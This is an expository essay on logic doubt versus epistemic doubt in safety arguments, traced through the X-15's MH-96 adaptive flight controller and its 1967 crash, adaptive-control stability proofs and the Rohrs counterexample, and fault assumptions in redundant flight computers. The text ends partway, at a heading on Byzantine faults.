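# Logic Doubt and Epistemic Doubt in Safety-Critical Engineering, and the Case for Adaptive Systems

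## The two kinds of doubt in a safety argument

Safety-critical systems, such as an airliner's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, or a car's brakes, are those whose failure can kill people or do other severe harm. In many industries, an authority must certify such a system before it enters service, which means formally accepting an argument that the system meets its safety requirements. That argument can fail because its reasoning is wrong or, even if the reasoning is sound, because it assumes something false about the world. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, calls doubt about the reasoning "logic doubt" and doubt about the assumptions "epistemic doubt".

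Designers of flight controls have mostly chosen fixed designs whose behaviour they can analyse completely. This keeps logic doubt low, but it relies on strong assumptions about how the aircraft and its surroundings will behave. Rushby has argued that resilience, the ability to keep providing acceptable service in conditions the designers didn't expect, is a reason to accept more logic doubt in exchange for weaker assumptions. The dispute is mostly about adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour in operation.

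### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers also call it a safety case. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". This qualification matters because nobody can argue that a system is safe everywhere. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), lists both evidence and "explicit assumptions" among the contents of the argument.

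Some industries do not write the argument down. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, specifies the evidence a developer must produce, and Rushby presumes that the committee members worked out the argument in their meetings.

A car's brakes give a small example (the figures are only for illustration). Suppose a manufacturer claims that the car stops within 55 metres of the moment when the driver presses the pedal. The design supplies one fact: the controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that the car is travelling at no more than 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and that tyres and road together allow a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². The evidence might be timing tests of the controller and track measurements of the tyres. The argument is schoolbook mechanics:

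$$d \;\le\; vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \;=\; 27.8 \times 0.2 + \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 8} \;\approx\; 53.8 \text{ metres}$$

Most safety arguments are far longer and much less tidy, but they share a general form. Assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S together imply the claim C:

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \wedge S \;\Rightarrow\; C$$

### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Logic doubt is doubt about whether the claim follows from the assumptions. Suppose an engineer forgets the 0.2 seconds, calculates 48.2 metres and claims that the car stops within 50. The claim does not follow from the assumptions, and it is false even if they are all true and the controller works perfectly.

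Epistemic doubt concerns the A's and the meaning of C. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, a paper for the SAFECOMP computer safety conference, defines it as doubt about how completely and accurately we know the system and its place in the world, including its requirements, environment and hazards. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the mechanics is still valid, but the car needs nearly 83 metres to stop.

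The meaning of C is easier to overlook. "Stops within 55 metres" stands in for "has safe brakes", but a car that stops in 50 metres while spinning across two lanes also satisfies the formula. Rushby's own example is Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God, which he verified using PVS, a program that checks formal proofs. The proof is formally correct, but he expects most readers to examine closely its premises and what its conclusion has come to mean.

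The way engineers state an assumption affects how much epistemic doubt it carries. A simulation model of the brakes gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, and the real car may differ from the model in any detail. The assumption that the car decelerates at 8 m/s² or more rules out fewer situations, so it is less likely to be false. Rushby therefore recommends that a safety case record knowledge about the world as simple constraints, such as a maximum stopping distance.

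The number of assumptions matters too. Rushby cites a theorem of probability logic showing that if the premises of a step imply its claim, doubt about the claim (one minus the confidence in it) is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this rule to a seven-component fragment of a safety case for an AI model and found that each component needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They caution that several independent lines of argument for one claim might do better than a single chain. The bound holds only if the implication is valid, so when the logic is flawed, confidence in the premises doesn't guarantee any confidence in the claim.

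Engineers distinguished verification from validation long before Rushby drew his related distinction. In verification they check a design or program against its specification ("did I build the system right?"), and in validation they check the specification against what the world requires ("did I build the right system?"). Rushby takes this division as evidence that the profession had already implicitly accepted his distinction, with verification corresponding to logic and validation to epistemology. The correspondence is rough, because much verification in practice consists of testing, which samples a program's behaviour, and Rushby's 2020 paper treats test results as evidence to weigh rather than as steps in a deduction.

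### Why a correct program can be unsafe

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires. Rushby contrasts correctness with perfection, a term from the literature on software reliability. A failure is a violation of a critical claim in operation, a fault is the cause of a failure, and a perfect system has no faults that could lead to a safety-relevant failure. Perfection therefore also depends on what correctness leaves out, namely whether the requirements are right and whether the compiler, operating system and hardware run the program as its programmers assumed.

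The slides for the same talk give an example. On 8 February 2005, two engines flamed out on an Airbus A340 near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found certain tanks critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, each a self-checking pair with a backup, and the design gave control of the data bus to whichever computer looked healthier. Both had fault indications, and the one that looked healthier got control even though it could not drive the bus. The backups stayed inactive because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. Rushby classes this software as correct but imperfect.

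Rushby gives a similar account of MCAS, the automatic flight-control function involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. As far as anyone knew in 2020, the software satisfied its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. In 2013 he had claimed that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with flawed system-level requirements, or with a mismatch between those and the software requirements, and that none began with a defect in the implementation. This is partly because airliner software is checked exceptionally thoroughly against its requirements, so the faults that survive tend to lie in the requirements themselves. He allows that other fields may differ.

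Why ask for freedom from faults, when a very low failure rate might seem enough? The answer has to do with how long the system must last. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which Rushby puts at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. He uses a formula due to Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo for the probability that software survives n flights without failure:

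$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_{F|f})^n$$

Here p_nf is the probability that the software has no faults, and p_F|f is the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. Software that certainly has a fault, but fails on only one flight in ten million, has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10⁸ flights. If assurance justifies 90% confidence that the software has no fault, its chance of surviving is at least 90%, however many flights it makes. But if a regulator accepted ten aircraft types on that basis, one of them would probably have faults, so Rushby also wants failure-free experience, built up from tests and early service. He concedes that such numbers rest on "very subjective grounds".

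### Randomness in the world

The two probabilities in the formula express different kinds of uncertainty. The chance of failure on a given flight reflects aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world. The 90% reflects epistemic uncertainty, because it is a degree of belief about a program that either has a fault or does not. Rushby explains the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows exactly how the coin is biased cannot predict the number of heads in a hundred tosses, and no further study will help. Uncertainty about the bias itself is epistemic, because a person can learn the bias by tossing the coin or finding out how the mint made it.

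It makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software because the circumstances that trigger a bug arise at random, even though the bug will cause the same failure whenever those circumstances recur. In the braking example, whether a driver meets ice on a particular morning is aleatory. The manufacturer may not know how often drivers meet ice, and may never have thought about ice at all.

Engineers can put aleatory uncertainty into the claim itself, for example as a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Logic doubt and epistemic doubt then apply to the argument for that claim, so aleatory uncertainty is not a third doubt about the argument.

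### Are there only two kinds?

Rushby says that "just two kinds of concern" underlie system safety. He adds that formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof, can largely eliminate logic doubt and free human experts to examine the premises.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites some evidence that people need help with the logic. William Greenwell and colleagues examined a small sample of three real industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all of them. Two reviewers read each case and differed considerably in the flaws they detected.

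The same paper also shows the limits of machine checking. Rushby translated a short published example of a safety case into PVS, which exposed a paragraph with no proper connection to the rest of the argument, a gap human readers tend to miss. Once he had repaired it, PVS proved the system safe against its three listed hazards. Rushby then imagines sceptical reviewers who ask whether the primary and secondary protection systems might fail together. The proof was valid, but it relied on the premise that there were no other hazards, and the only support for that premise was somebody's hazard analysis. People are not especially good at judging such premises either because, as Rushby acknowledges, they tend to look for evidence that confirms a case they already believe.

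Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalisation improves safety arguments or is worth its cost, and points out that it may limit their audience to people who can read formal logic. If he is right, formalisation may reduce logic doubt but increase epistemic doubt, since brake engineers are the people best placed to notice a false assumption about brakes. Rushby answers that reviewers can explore a formal case interactively, removing a premise to see whether the proof still goes through. His worked example is too small to show whether brake engineers would do this.

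Proof tools rest on their own assumptions. Rushby says in his slides that verification removes logic doubt, subject to caveats about the soundness of methods and tools, and by 2020 he treats the possibility that a prover is unsound as an objection to the evidence it produces. Mechanical proof therefore replaces doubt about thousands of particular inferences with doubt about whether one tool works, which is a question of fact about the world. This is usually an improvement, particularly when many people have used the prover on many problems.

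Forgotten assumptions are harder to classify. If the manufacturer had left road grip off the list, the implication would fail. That looks like a logical flaw, but it would happen because nobody thought of wet roads. In his 2013 papers, Rushby counts incomplete knowledge of hazards as epistemic doubt, but in his 2020 paper he lists an overlooked objection under what is "logically wrong or missing". His remedy is to add an explicit premise that the list is complete and support it with evidence, such as the method and diligence of the hazard analysis. The argument is then valid again, and all the doubt is about whether that premise is true.

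Other writers on assurance reject the remedy. They hold that safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence and subclaims strongly suggest the conclusion but don't imply it. On that view, any step can be uncertain, and the two doubts are harder to separate. Rushby replies that an inductive step leaves its gap unstated, so nobody has to defend it. He is right that an author can always close the gap by adding a premise. But that makes "exactly two kinds" more a consequence of how he writes arguments than a discovery about safety. The distinction is still useful because the two doubts are resolved differently. Calculation can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but only investigating the world can settle whether the premises are true.

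### From fixed gains to learning in flight

Designers also differ in how much of a system's behaviour they settle before it enters service. A feedback controller measures the gap between the commanded motion and the actual one, and multiplies it by a number, the gain, to decide how far to move a control surface. Controllers fall into rough grades according to what can change that number:

1. Fixed gains: designers choose one set of values, and nothing alters them in service.
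2. Scheduled gains: an aircraft that is low, slow and heavy needs different gains from one that is high, fast and light, so designers compute and check a table beforehand, and the controller looks up the entry for the current flight condition.
3. Gains adjusted in flight: the controller compares the aircraft's response with the desired response and keeps changing its gains, by a rule that the designers wrote, to bring the two together.
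4. Learning in flight: the controller also forms its own model of how the aircraft behaves, for instance in the weights of a neural network, and revises it as data come in.

A static design's behaviour is fixed and fully specified before it enters service. Designs with fixed or scheduled gains are static. An adaptive system changes its own parameters, structure or rules during operation, in response to what it observes. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes the same distinction. It does not count looking up a value in a table as adaptation, because the designers analysed every entry in advance. The distinction between adjusting gains and learning is less sharp. The slides for Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* show nearly the same controller twice, once with a neural network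 and once with recursive least squares, a statistical method that updates its estimates with each new measurement.

A system can use a neural network without being adaptive. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an aircraft fuel gauge for which two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained a network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system. The developers then froze the network, so the gauge in service was a static design. An adaptive controller can be deterministic, responding identically every time to an identical history, but an analyst has to know that history to predict its performance. For an adaptive system, S in the general form above stands for every controller the adjustment rule might produce.

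Rushby observes that designers can often trade one kind of doubt for the other. Weaker assumptions about the world are less likely to be wrong, but they usually require a more complex system, whose safety is harder to prove. A simpler design with stronger assumptions is easier to prove safe, but its assumptions are more likely to be wrong.

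## 1950s to 1980s: adaptive flight control is tried, and its stability proofs are questioned

Flight-control engineers met this trade-off in the 1950s, when new aircraft flew over such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that no single set of gains suited the whole flight. The force from a control surface is proportional to the dynamic pressure,

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$$

where ρ is the density of the air and V is the airspeed. An aircraft that doubles its speed at the same altitude gets roughly four times the force from the same movement of the surface. If it climbs into air a tenth as dense and holds its speed, it gets a tenth. A gain high enough to steady the aircraft in thin air may therefore make it oscillate violently lower down, while a gain that is safe lower down may do almost nothing in thin air.

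In response, designers could schedule the gains from a table or build a controller that adjusted its own gains, according to lecture slides by Naira Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois. How well a table works depends on how well designers know the aerodynamics in advance and how well the aircraft measures its own flight condition. Both the knowledge and the measurements were limited on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It exceeded Mach 6 and 350,000 feet, but its pilots used airspeed and altitude from pressure sensors only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet.

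### How the MH-96 set its own gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) traces the "self-adaptive" idea to Air Force studies of 1956 and later trials on F-94 and F-101 aircraft. In June 1959 the Air Force ordered an adaptive system for the X-15. Honeywell's design, the MH-96, first flew on the third X-15 on 20 December 1961. The other two X-15s kept conventional dampers, whose gains changed only when the pilot selected new ones.

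The MH-96 depended on high gain. If the controller multiplies the error by K and the control surface has effectiveness B, then in the simplest case the aircraft settles at a fraction KB/(1 + KB) of the rate the pilot commands. When KB is 20, that fraction is 95%. If a change in the air then halves the surface's effectiveness, the fraction falls only to 91%, and the pilot hardly notices.

The gain cannot rise indefinitely, because the servos and hydraulic actuators take time to move. Above a critical gain, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the motion it should oppose, and the oscillation grows. The critical value of K is lower when B is higher, so a controller that stays at the edge of oscillation has roughly the right gain for the current conditions without measuring the air.

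The system worked as follows:

1. An electrical network converted the pilot's stick movement into the desired rate of pitch or roll. This network, called the model, responded with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The controller subtracted the aircraft's measured rate from the model's output, multiplied the difference by the variable gain and drove the control surfaces with the result.
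3. A filter picked out any oscillation near the natural frequency of the loop of servos and actuators. This frequency lay above the aircraft's own natural frequency and below that of its structure.
4. A circuit turned the size of that oscillation into a voltage and compared it with a fixed reference.
5. If the oscillation was smaller than the reference, a motor raised the gain. If it was larger, the motor lowered the gain. The gain thus rose until a small, steady oscillation appeared, and the circuit then tried to hold it there.

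Engineers call a steady oscillation of this kind a limit cycle. The MH-96 also used its gain to control when it armed the small rockets that steer the aircraft where there is almost no air. Thompson and Welsh (1970) report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the rockets armed when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and disarmed when it fell to 60%.

This method needs almost no assumptions about aerodynamics, but it assumes that oscillation at one frequency comes from too much gain. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some of that frequency, and each could lower the gain when it should have stayed high. Large, slow signals could cause the opposite error by saturating the electronics and hiding the oscillation, so that the gain climbed past its critical value and the loop became unstable.

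### The flight record

The third X-15 flew 65 times with the MH-96. Two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components during maintenance. The system had two channels, and when one failed, the adaptive circuit in the other raised its gain to compensate. This improved reliability, but it also meant the pilot could fly without knowing about a fault.

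The MH-96's benefit was clearest during re-entry, when dynamic pressure rises rapidly from almost nothing. With the fixed-gain dampers, an oscillation often lasted into the period of heavy deceleration, and the pilot could not easily stop it by hand because its frequency kept changing. The MH-96 damped the motion earlier. It also tolerated large errors in the designers' knowledge of the aircraft. On a simulator, NASA's engineers varied two stability coefficients until a pilot could not fly the aircraft unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

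In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally. Thompson, a former X-15 pilot, and Welsh also report that the gain was usually not at its critical value. Pilots rarely noticed, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. An engineer could read this as evidence that the system was robust, but it is also evidence that this aircraft seldom needed the gain adjustment the adaptive circuit was meant to provide.

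NASA describes two flights on which the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and they could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. With the pitch gain far above its critical value, a fairly modest command drove the surfaces to that limit. Pitch control then used all the available movement and left none for roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

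Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its last flight. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr, 2014), the aircraft dropped from its B-52 carrier at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc, and for nearly three minutes it put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems.

Adams then reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and switched his main attitude indicator to a special precision mode while the lights were still on. Meanwhile, the noise repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gain, which disarmed the steering rockets for almost all of the flight above the atmosphere. No warning light showed that the rockets were disarmed. According to Thompson and Welsh, they happened to rearm just before he began each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded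 each time.

The aircraft's heading began to drift slowly during a manoeuvre in which Adams rocked the wings. At 10:33:05 he switched to the separate manual rocket control and then turned the aircraft further in the wrong direction. Ground controllers told him twice that he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5.

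During the spin, the gain rose to its maximum because Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation masked the oscillation that normally lowered it. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, and Adams lost effective control of pitch and roll. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds later, at about 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

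In its January 1968 report, the NASA and Air Force board that investigated the crash judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications and turned the aircraft at least 90 degrees from its path. It thought he might have misread the display, been distracted or had vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* adds that the board found that technical and aerodynamic problems had significantly increased his workload, and that it recommended a heading display in the control room.

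NASA reopened the case decades later, when it was planning an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. Barshi and colleagues, who took part, give more weight to the organisation's role than the board's verdict on Adams suggests. Management had not required environmental tests for experiments it considered non-critical, and neither the aircraft nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to the danger. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They do list errors he made, including forgetting to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, and they conclude that the loads from its oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive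 flight control.

Thompson and Welsh had already concluded in 1970 that the controller "functioned as designed", but that its design had not allowed for this combination of conditions and pilot response. They held the adaptive idea partly to blame, because adaptation was meant to cope with such practical imperfections, but they also noted that faster actuators or separate control surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular failure.

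In Rushby's terms, the arcing motor is a clear case of epistemic doubt. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and NASA (2015) explains that engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude, without knowing that the bought-in motor contained a high-voltage part. The final oscillation also involved logic doubt. Engineers knew about the rate limit and had seen the problem on the simulator and in flight, but they had no argument that the gain changer would keep the oscillation small despite that limit.

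They might have found this through mathematical analysis. The later NASA team used describing-function analysis to help explain the limit cycle. This method, which was available when the X-15 flew, replaces a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, with a gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. Jeb Orr, who led the technical work on the control system, thought designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle.

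### Gain scheduling and stability margins

Thompson and Welsh concluded that designers should first see what a simpler system could do. Fixed-gain dampers had given the other X-15s satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6. If one gain was not enough, designers could schedule several.

To build a gain schedule, engineers choose a set of flight conditions that covers the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes. For each condition, they make a linear model of how the aircraft responds to small disturbances, choose gains for that model and check them. In flight, the controller interpolates between the gains for the nearest conditions.

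The check at each point relies on two numbers. Imagine cutting the feedback loop and sending a sine wave of frequency ω through the controller, the actuators and the aircraft. The wave comes back larger or smaller, and delayed. Its relative size and its delay, expressed as an angle, make up the loop response L(jω). If the returning wave is exactly as large as the original and half a cycle late, feedback sustains the oscillation. Engineers measure how far the design is from that point:

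$$\text{gain margin} = \frac{1}{|L(j\omega_{180})|}, \qquad \text{phase margin} = 180^\circ + \angle L(j\omega_c)$$

The wave returns half a cycle late at ω₁₈₀ and at its original size at ω_c. In an ordinary stable loop, the gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could increase before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the delay, expressed as an angle, that could be added before the loop became unstable. A common requirement for military aircraft is a gain margin of 2 (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

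These margins allow for small errors in the designers' model. With a gain margin of 2, the control surfaces can be up to twice as effective as the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. If ω_c is 5 radians per second, a phase margin of 45 degrees allows about 0.16 seconds of unexpected delay. The MH-96's designers deliberately gave up this reserve. Thompson and Welsh say that they wanted the servo loop to run with a gain margin of nearly zero, so that its gain would always be as high as possible.

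A scheduled design still assumes that the sensors report the flight condition correctly and that the aircraft behaves roughly as its model does, which it may not do after damage. The checks also show only that the aircraft would be stable if the gains stayed at any one entry, but the gains change in flight. Engineers usually address this by arguing that flight conditions change slowly compared with the control loop, and by running simulations between the points. The same restriction appears when designers add adaptation to a schedule. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that such a system's motions stay bounded if its commands vary slowly enough.

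### An adaptive controller with a stability proof

Early self-adjusting controllers used rules that seemed sensible but did not guarantee stability. One was the "MIT rule", which changes each gain in the direction that should reduce the squared error. In 1966 Patrick Parks showed that this rule could make a system unstable, and he derived an update rule from a stability proof instead. A system with one unknown number shows how his method works.

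Let x be the aircraft's roll rate and u the control input:

$$x' = ax + u$$

The prime means rate of change. The constant a is unknown. If it is negative, a disturbance dies away without help, and if it is positive, the disturbance grows. The designers want the aircraft to behave like a model with a positive constant m of their choice, where r is the pilot's command:

$$x_m' = -m x_m + m r$$

They use the control u = −kx + mr. If they knew a, they could set k to k* = a + m, and the aircraft would match the model exactly. Since they do not, they let k change according to the error e = x − x_m:

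$$k' = g\,e\,x$$

Here g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

$$e' = (a-k)x + m x_m = -me - (k-k^*)x$$

Now define a quantity that combines the tracking error and the gain error:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}$$

V is never negative, and it is zero only when both errors are zero. Its rate of change is

$$V' = e e' + \frac{(k-k^*)k'}{g} = -me^2 - (k-k^*)ex + (k-k^*)ex = -me^2$$

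The two terms containing the unknown k* cancel, which is why the designers chose that update rule. V can never increase, so neither e nor k can grow without limit. If the command is bounded, e also tends to zero, by Barbalat's lemma. These results hold for any constant a, so the designers do not even need to know whether the aircraft is stable without control.

The proof does not show that k reaches k*. Take a = 1, m = 2 and g = 1, so that k* = 3. Start with k = 0 and the model at rest, and give no command. The equations can then be solved for x in terms of k:

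$$x^2 = x_0^2 + 2k - k^2$$

If the initial disturbance x₀ is 1, the motion dies out when k reaches 2.41. If x₀ is 2, k stops at 3.24. The gain stops changing once there is no error left to correct, whatever value it has reached. A steady, non-zero command would bring k to 3, the right gain, because the aircraft could then match the model only at that value. With more unknowns, the commands must be more varied.

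The proof also does not guarantee that the disturbance stays small. If x₀ is 0.1, the disturbance grows to about 1.0 before the gain is high enough to reverse it, even though V decreases throughout. The aircraft would therefore satisfy the theorem but violate a safety claim such as "the roll rate never exceeds 0.5".

### The Rohrs counterexample

Around 1980 several research groups extended such proofs to much more general systems. Lena Valavani co-wrote one of these extended proofs. With Charles Rohrs, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, she also co-wrote the best-known criticism of the proofs, which they presented in 1982 and published in full in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

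They took a simple plant, meaning the thing under control, and added fast dynamics that the controller's designers had left out:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

In this notation, s stands for taking a rate of change. The first factor is the plant in the designers' model, x' = −x + 2u. The second is a lag, such as an actuator might add, that settles about fifteen times faster. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The example assumed that the designers did not know the strength of the input either, so the controller had two adjustable gains, u = −kx + lr, each with an update rule of the kind derived above. Without the fast lag, the ideal values are k = 1 and l = 1.5, and the stability proof is valid.

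The lag looks harmless to a designer who uses fixed gains. With constant gains, the complete plant remains stable until k exceeds about 17, so a controller with k = 1 has a gain margin of about 17, well above the normal requirement of 2.

Rohrs and his colleagues gave the adaptive controller the command

$$r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1\,t)$$

In their simulation the gains drifted upwards until the system became unstable. This happened because, at 16.1 radians per second, the complete plant's output lags its input by half a cycle and so moves in the opposite direction. When the command is positive, the output is too low, so the update rule raises l. At this frequency a larger l pushes the output further in the wrong direction, which increases the error and raises l again. The feedback gain k also rises, because e and x now tend to have the same sign, and it eventually passes its limit.

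Nor does the trouble require a fast command. They also found instability with a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance in the measured output. The one-parameter controller shows how this can happen. Suppose that there is no command and that the sensor adds noise n. The controller treats x + n as the roll rate, and since the model is at rest, it treats x + n as the error too:

$$k' = g(x+n)^2 \ge 0$$

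The gain k can only rise. This is harmless in the textbook plant, where any k larger than a gives stability, but the actuators in a real aircraft put an upper limit on the stable values of k.

The counterexample exposes epistemic doubt. The theorem and its algebra were correct, but the premise that the plant had no dynamics beyond those in the equation was false. In the proof, the terms in V' cancel only if a gain error affects e' immediately, and an actuator delays that effect.

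This form of adaptive control weakens the assumption about a, which can have any constant value, but it needs a stronger assumption about everything else. A small omission from the model can ruin an adaptive controller, whereas a fixed controller would lose only part of its margin. Rohrs and his colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence on real plants.

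Some specialists thought the tests unfair. Karl Johan Åström, who analysed them in 1983, pointed out that the commands gave the controller too little information at the low frequencies where its model was accurate. Commands with more low-frequency variation can keep the gains near sensible values. The mathematical point is fair, but a designer who relies on it must assume that pilots will provide enough of this variation, and a pilot holding a steady course provides very little.

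### The repairs and what they cost

Researchers spent much of the 1980s changing the update rules to stop the gains from drifting. Three of these changes are still in common use, and the one-parameter controller is enough to illustrate each.

A **dead zone** stops adaptation when the error is small. If an unknown disturbance, never larger than D, acts on the aircraft, V' is at most −m|e|² + D|e|, which is negative only when |e| is greater than D/m. Below that size, the error may reflect the disturbance rather than a wrong gain, so the designers freeze k. Adaptation then no longer reduces the remaining error, which may stay as large as 0.1 when D = 0.2 and m = 2. The designers must also know D beforehand. If they guess too low, drift can return, and if they guess too high, the aircraft tracks its commands poorly.

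**Sigma-modification**, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović introduced, adds a leak that constantly pulls the gain towards zero:

$$k' = g(ex - \sigma k)$$

The small positive constant σ sets the strength of the leak. The designer does not need to know the size of the disturbance, and V now decreases whenever the errors are large enough. But the leak continues even when k is correct. If the aircraft is unstable without control and receives no command, the gain leaks away until it can only just hold the aircraft, and x settles at √(σa) or −√(σa). With a = 1 and σ = 0.01, this leaves a permanent error of 0.1 even without a disturbance, whereas the original rule would have removed the error.

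**Projection** confines k to a range that the designers choose in advance. When k reaches the end of the range, the controller ignores any update that would take it further. If k* is inside the range, the original proof still holds, because the ignored updates would only have moved k away from k*. The range is hard to choose because it must include every gain the aircraft might need, perhaps after damage, and exclude gains that would excite the neglected dynamics. In the Rohrs plant, a ceiling of 10 on k would stay below the constant-gain limit of 17, but only someone who had analysed the fast lag would know that. Even then, the limit of 17 was calculated for a constant gain, and the controller keeps changing k.

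The MH-96 had a fixed maximum gain, which was useful in thin air but far too high in dense air. A limit that suited both would have to change with dynamic pressure, so the designers would again need air data and a table.

With these changes, researchers could prove that the errors stay bounded when the disturbances or neglected dynamics are small enough. The assumptions are more realistic, but designers now have to justify numbers such as D or the permitted range of k. The conclusion is also weaker, because the error may only stay within a bound instead of going to zero as in the original theorem, and that bound can be too large to be useful to a pilot.

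### Flying the accident again in simulation

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked what this later theory would have meant for Adams's flight. Their controller derives its adaptation from a stability proof, as above, but also includes a gain schedule and allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. An earlier conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation that combined a detailed model of the MH-96 with a nonlinear model of the aircraft that could move and rotate in every direction. When they reproduced the conditions that led to the MH-96's failure, the simulated aircraft lost control with the MH-96 but recovered with their controller.

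This is reasonable evidence that an adaptive controller could avoid the MH-96's failure, but weaker evidence that adaptation was the best remedy. Barshi and colleagues believe that Adams would probably have avoided the final oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off, and the X-15 handled acceptably at minimum gain. A well-designed gain schedule without adaptation might have done as well, so it would be more useful for a designer to compare the new controller with that.

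The new controller accounts for limits on the control surfaces' position, but in the fatal dive the surfaces had reached their maximum speed. If the aircraft recovered in a simulation that included a speed limit, the result would be encouraging, but it would not follow from the proof, which covers only position.

The controller might have helped earlier in the flight. Thompson and Welsh say the automatic rockets would have resisted Adams's mistaken turn if they had been armed. But Dydek and colleagues designed their controller knowing how the flight had ended, and could choose the simulation's conditions accordingly. An engineer running the same simulation in 1966 would have had no reason to include an arcing motor in a wing-tip pod.

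## 1978 to 1993: redundant flight computers and the choice of fault assumptions

Like the engineers who trusted the X-15's wing-tip motor, designers of digital flight computers must assume beforehand what each part of the system might do when it fails.

*A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) describes two ways to choose fault assumptions. Designers can list specific kinds of fault and plan a response to each. This uses the hardware most efficiently, but a fault missing from the list may bring the system down, and the many responses complicate the design. Alternatively, designers can assume nothing about how a failed part behaves. Their assumptions then cover every kind of fault, but they need more computers and an algorithm that is hard to get right. Some designers of flight computers chose the second approach, accepting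 more logic doubt in return for less epistemic doubt.

### Three computers and a majority vote

An aircraft that cannot fly without its computer needs something more reliable than one computer. Engineers usually run the same program on three computers and take a majority vote on their outputs. The vote fails only when at least two computers fail. If each computer fails independently with probability p during a flight, the probability of that is about 3p². With p = 10⁻⁴, voting reduces the chance of failure from one in ten thousand to about three in a hundred million.

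SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) was an experimental flight computer whose designers at SRI published its architecture in 1978. Several computers ran the same workload roughly in step and voted on the results. The vote itself requires no assumption about how a failed computer behaves, because two good computers outvote a faulty one whatever it outputs.

However, the working computers must produce identical outputs, so they need identical inputs. Many inputs have a single source, such as a sensor wired to one computer, which passes the reading to the others. If this link fails and delivers 4 to the first computer, 5 to the second and 9 to the third, all three calculate correctly but get different answers. A single fault can therefore leave the vote without a majority even when every computer is working.

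A Byzantine fault is one with no restriction on behaviour, so a failed part may send different values to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which compares computers to generals camped around a city. The generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things.

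### Why one Byzantine fault takes four computers

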